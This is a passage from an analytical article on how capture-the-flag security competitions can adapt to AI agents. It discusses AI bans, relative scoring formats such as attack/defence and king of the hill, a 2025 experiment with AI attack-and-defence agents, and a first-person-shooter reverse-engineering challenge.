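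An AI ban is easier to enforce on site, and Debono also suggests hardware challenges and escape rooms for on-site events. But meeting in person doesn't by itself stop teams from automating. BSidesSF gave prizes only to teams with someone on site, according to CTFtime (2026), and its leading teams still automated everything.

To keep AI out, organisers also have to control the computers and the network. *CTFs and AI* lists dozens of possible measures, but almost all have a weakness. Players can get around a blocked network with a phone. Supplying laptops without internet access is expensive, and players prefer their own machines. Monitoring players' screens works only while somebody is watching. Challenges on isolated equipment worked well at Ph0wn, which used Minitels (French terminals from before the web), but this approach limits the kinds of challenges that authors can write.

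Debono also proposes a version of LiveCTF without AI, in which players share their screens and the fastest wins. Viewers could see whether an agent was doing the work, but not whether the player had a second computer out of view. Apvrille objects to broadcasting a player's screen because hackers don't like to reveal all their methods. The format also suits short races between a few people, so it can't easily replace a contest for hundreds of teams.

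### Scoring teams against each other

Debono thinks the underlying problem is absolute scoring. Once agents can solve nearly every challenge, the scoreboard has a ceiling, and mostly luck and token budgets separate the teams below it. Attack/defence and king of the hill have no such ceiling, because each team's score depends on how well its rivals play.

In king of the hill, each team submits something like a bot, an exploit or a strategy. The organisers' software runs all the submissions repeatedly and awards points by rank in each scoring round, or tick.

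Debono objects that adding up the points from every tick punishes teams that take longer to find a better solution. Suppose first place earns ten points per tick and second place six, as in the DEF CON 26 finals. A team with a crude bot leads for the first 60 of 100 ticks and then drops to second, for 840 points. A rival enters a much better bot at tick 61 and leads until the end, but gets only 400. For the better bot to win, the last 40 ticks would have to be worth about four times as much as the others. Counting only each team's best 20 ticks would produce a tie at 200.

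Debono has more objections to attack/defence:

- A team needs several people to be competitive.
- Some scoring systems leave a team that falls behind with no way to catch up.
- Preparation and clever use of the rules can matter more than finding the best attacks or writing the best patches.

Teams gain from tactics such as disguising their patches and using software that automatically copies rivals' attacks, and AI can speed up both. The concern is reasonable, since at the 2025 DEF CON final the SRLabs author's team successfully copied attacks it didn't fully understand.

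Debono also thinks it is a mistake to rely on optimisation challenges, such as writing the shortest possible program, because language models are good at making repeated small improvements. Apvrille thinks AI isn't very good at optimisation yet. Players from Organizers said that "guessy" challenges are hard for AI, but Apvrille finds that AI is usually better at them than people are. None of them gives measurements.

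### Does attack/defence favour people?

Alias Robotics wants attack/defence to replace Jeopardy as the standard test. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that attack/defence tests adaptive reasoning and resilience, which "remain uniquely human, for now". They cite a 2025 experiment by Francesco Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs*, but it included no human teams.

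The researchers ran 23 matches on Battlegrounds, a Hack The Box platform. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and both sides used CAI with Claude Sonnet 4. Each side had one agent to attack the opponent's machine and another to defend its own, which had the same weaknesses. The 23 matches therefore produced 46 results:

| Outcome | Number of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
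| Patched at least one weakness | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched and kept every service available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Patched, kept services available and let nobody in | 7 | 15.2% |

Patching was significantly more common than breaking in (p = 0.019), but the difference disappeared once a successful defence also had to keep the services available. Balassone's team presents this as evidence against the view that AI favours attackers. The evidence is weak because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 14 percentage points in favour of defence to 22 in favour of attack.

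Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. The researchers attribute three of the other 11 results to captured flags, but captured flags decided only one match. In the other two, both sides had captured the same number of flags, and the winner had kept its services running better.

The experiment shows that these agents were bad at repairing a system without breaking it. They often changed settings unrelated to the weakness, and people had to redirect them. But human players might also break services with only 15 minutes to work, and because no human team took part, nobody can say who would have done better. Hack The Box closed Battlegrounds in June 2025, which prevented further matches.

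*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), from the same company, reports that models with good security knowledge aren't necessarily good at attack and defence. That finding compares models' knowledge with their practical skill, so it doesn't show a human advantage either.

The collegiate defence contests come closer to testing whether these abilities are "uniquely human", because they included human teams. In both the regional and the national final of 2026, Claude's agents finished behind several student teams but ahead of four others, which suggests the abilities are not unique to humans. However, the agents only had to defend, and the students could use Claude too.

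Sperisen and colleagues want evaluations to include active defenders because CTFs may be close to saturation. This is a good reason to use adversarial tests, but tests that are harder for AI may also be harder for people. In *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, Shapira (2026) recommends attack/defence as particularly suitable for contests between AI systems, and recommends separate contests for people who don't use AI.

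To test the claim directly, organisers would need to enter autonomous agents in a full-length attack/defence contest against experienced human teams that don't use AI. Mayhem competed under roughly these conditions in 2016 and finished last, but within 2% of the next team.

### A shooter in place of a flag

In June 2026, Debono tried relative scoring in minions-in-16k, a reverse-engineering challenge in the form of a first-person shooter. Teams had to work out how the game program communicated with its server, then write cheats and bots to beat the other teams. The score depended on how well a team used a weakness after finding it. One player noticed a flaw in a rival's bot and exploited it by waiting above the bot.

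This kind of challenge needs different scoring software. rCTF's *Scoring* describes a "dynamic" setting in which the organisers' own program sends each team's current points to the scoreboard and players don't submit a flag. The points can differ between teams and can fall as well as rise. This setting is different from the dynamic scoring of ordinary Jeopardy contests.

Debono, who wrote the challenge, judges that the scoreboard measured each team's effort well and reports that teams took different approaches, but doesn't say how much of the work agents did. An agent can improve a bot's win rate step by step, and Debono gave up on optimisation challenges because they also give agents a number to improve this way. Here, though, the opponents keep changing, so a strategy that wins in one hour may lose in the next.

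Debono acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to apply the idea to cryptography, web or binary exploitation, and that the game rewarded tactics that had little to do with solving a security problem. The format allows AI, and the goal is for people's decisions to matter even when every team uses agents.

OtterSec has committed $100,000 to experiments like this through its Save CTFs Fund, and it is becoming more selective about sponsoring Jeopardy contests. Applicants have to explain their format, their budget and how they will deal with AI. The sample application is for a contest with ten game servers and a $5,000 budget, so the fund could pay for 20 contests of that size. OtterSec also develops rCTF, so it has an interest in the kind of scoring rCTF supports, though the software is open source.

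Debono also wants to run an on-site contest. Teams would qualify by submitting challenges with relative scoring for the other teams to play. This would give people a reason to write challenges again, since a good one would earn them a place.
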